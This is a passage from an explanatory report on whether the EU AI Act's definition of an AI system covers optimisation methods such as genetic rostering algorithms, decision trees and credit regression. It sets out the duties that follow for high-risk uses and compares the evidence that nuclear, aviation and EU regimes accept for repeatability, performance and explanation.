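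A genetic algorithm for rosters is harder to classify. The Act may cover it as a search and optimisation method, or exclude it as a decades-old heuristic that works by trial and error under rules that people wrote. The case for exclusion seems stronger because the passage on exclusions is more specific, but the European Commission says that each system needs its own assessment and rules out any exhaustive list.

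The reasoning behind the exclusions is also strained, because some of the excluded optimisation systems use machine learning. The guidelines say that the excluded systems don't go beyond "basic data processing", which they define as following fixed instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling. The ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticised the guidelines the day after the Commission approved the draft.

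Whether the EU AI Act covers a system depends largely on whether the system learns, and hardly at all on whether its results vary or anyone can explain them. The Act may cover a small decision tree that learned from data, even though the tree always gives the same answer and fits on one page. It may exclude a genetic algorithm that returns a different, unexplained roster on every run.

### What follows for legal duties

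The European Commission says that the vast majority of systems that meet the Act's definition of an AI system will not be subject to any requirements under it. Depending on how a system is used, the Act prohibits some practices, imposes a full set of requirements on high-risk systems and applies transparency rules to a few other kinds.

Employment is one of the high-risk areas, and it includes systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A roster program that uses only working patterns and eligibility probably doesn't do this. If the company added a model that learned to predict employee absences and assigned shifts accordingly, the program would be much more likely to count as both AI and high-risk, even if the search stayed the same.

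The exclusions can therefore matter a great deal in sensitive uses. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out that lenders often assess credit risk with regression, which the guidelines name as an established optimisation method. Credit assessment by an AI system could be high-risk. A lender or employer whose system falls outside the definition still has to obey data-protection and employment law.

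Once they apply, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems include logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The system must also perform consistently, but it doesn't have to produce identical outputs on every run. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a roster, a comparison with the best roster that gives the person Saturday off would explain the decision better than a log of the search.

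### What each regime accepts as evidence

| Regime | Repeatability | Statistical performance | Explanation | Bounded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, on Adelard's advice | Useful for investigating errors, but not enough | Supports the case, but can't establish high reliability | Desirable for operators, but mostly unavailable | Strong evidence of safety, but not of benefit |
| Conventional aviation software | Expected in tests | Does not replace tests of each requirement | Reviewers must be able to follow the design and code | Testable as a requirement |
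| Draft aviation standard for machine learning | Follows from freezing the model, if the hardware and software behave repeatably | The main evidence, up to Level C | Needs of pilots and other users are outside the first issue | Can form part of the wider system's safety case |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Consistent performance, not identical outputs | Providers must state the system's accuracy | Users must be able to interpret outputs, and affected people can request explanations | One way to control risk |

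None of the four generally requires proof that a search found the best answer. The nuclear standard comes closest, because an operator has to consider whether another practicable option would reduce the risk further. If a second run of the same search finds a safer setting at no extra cost, the operator would struggle to justify the first setting.
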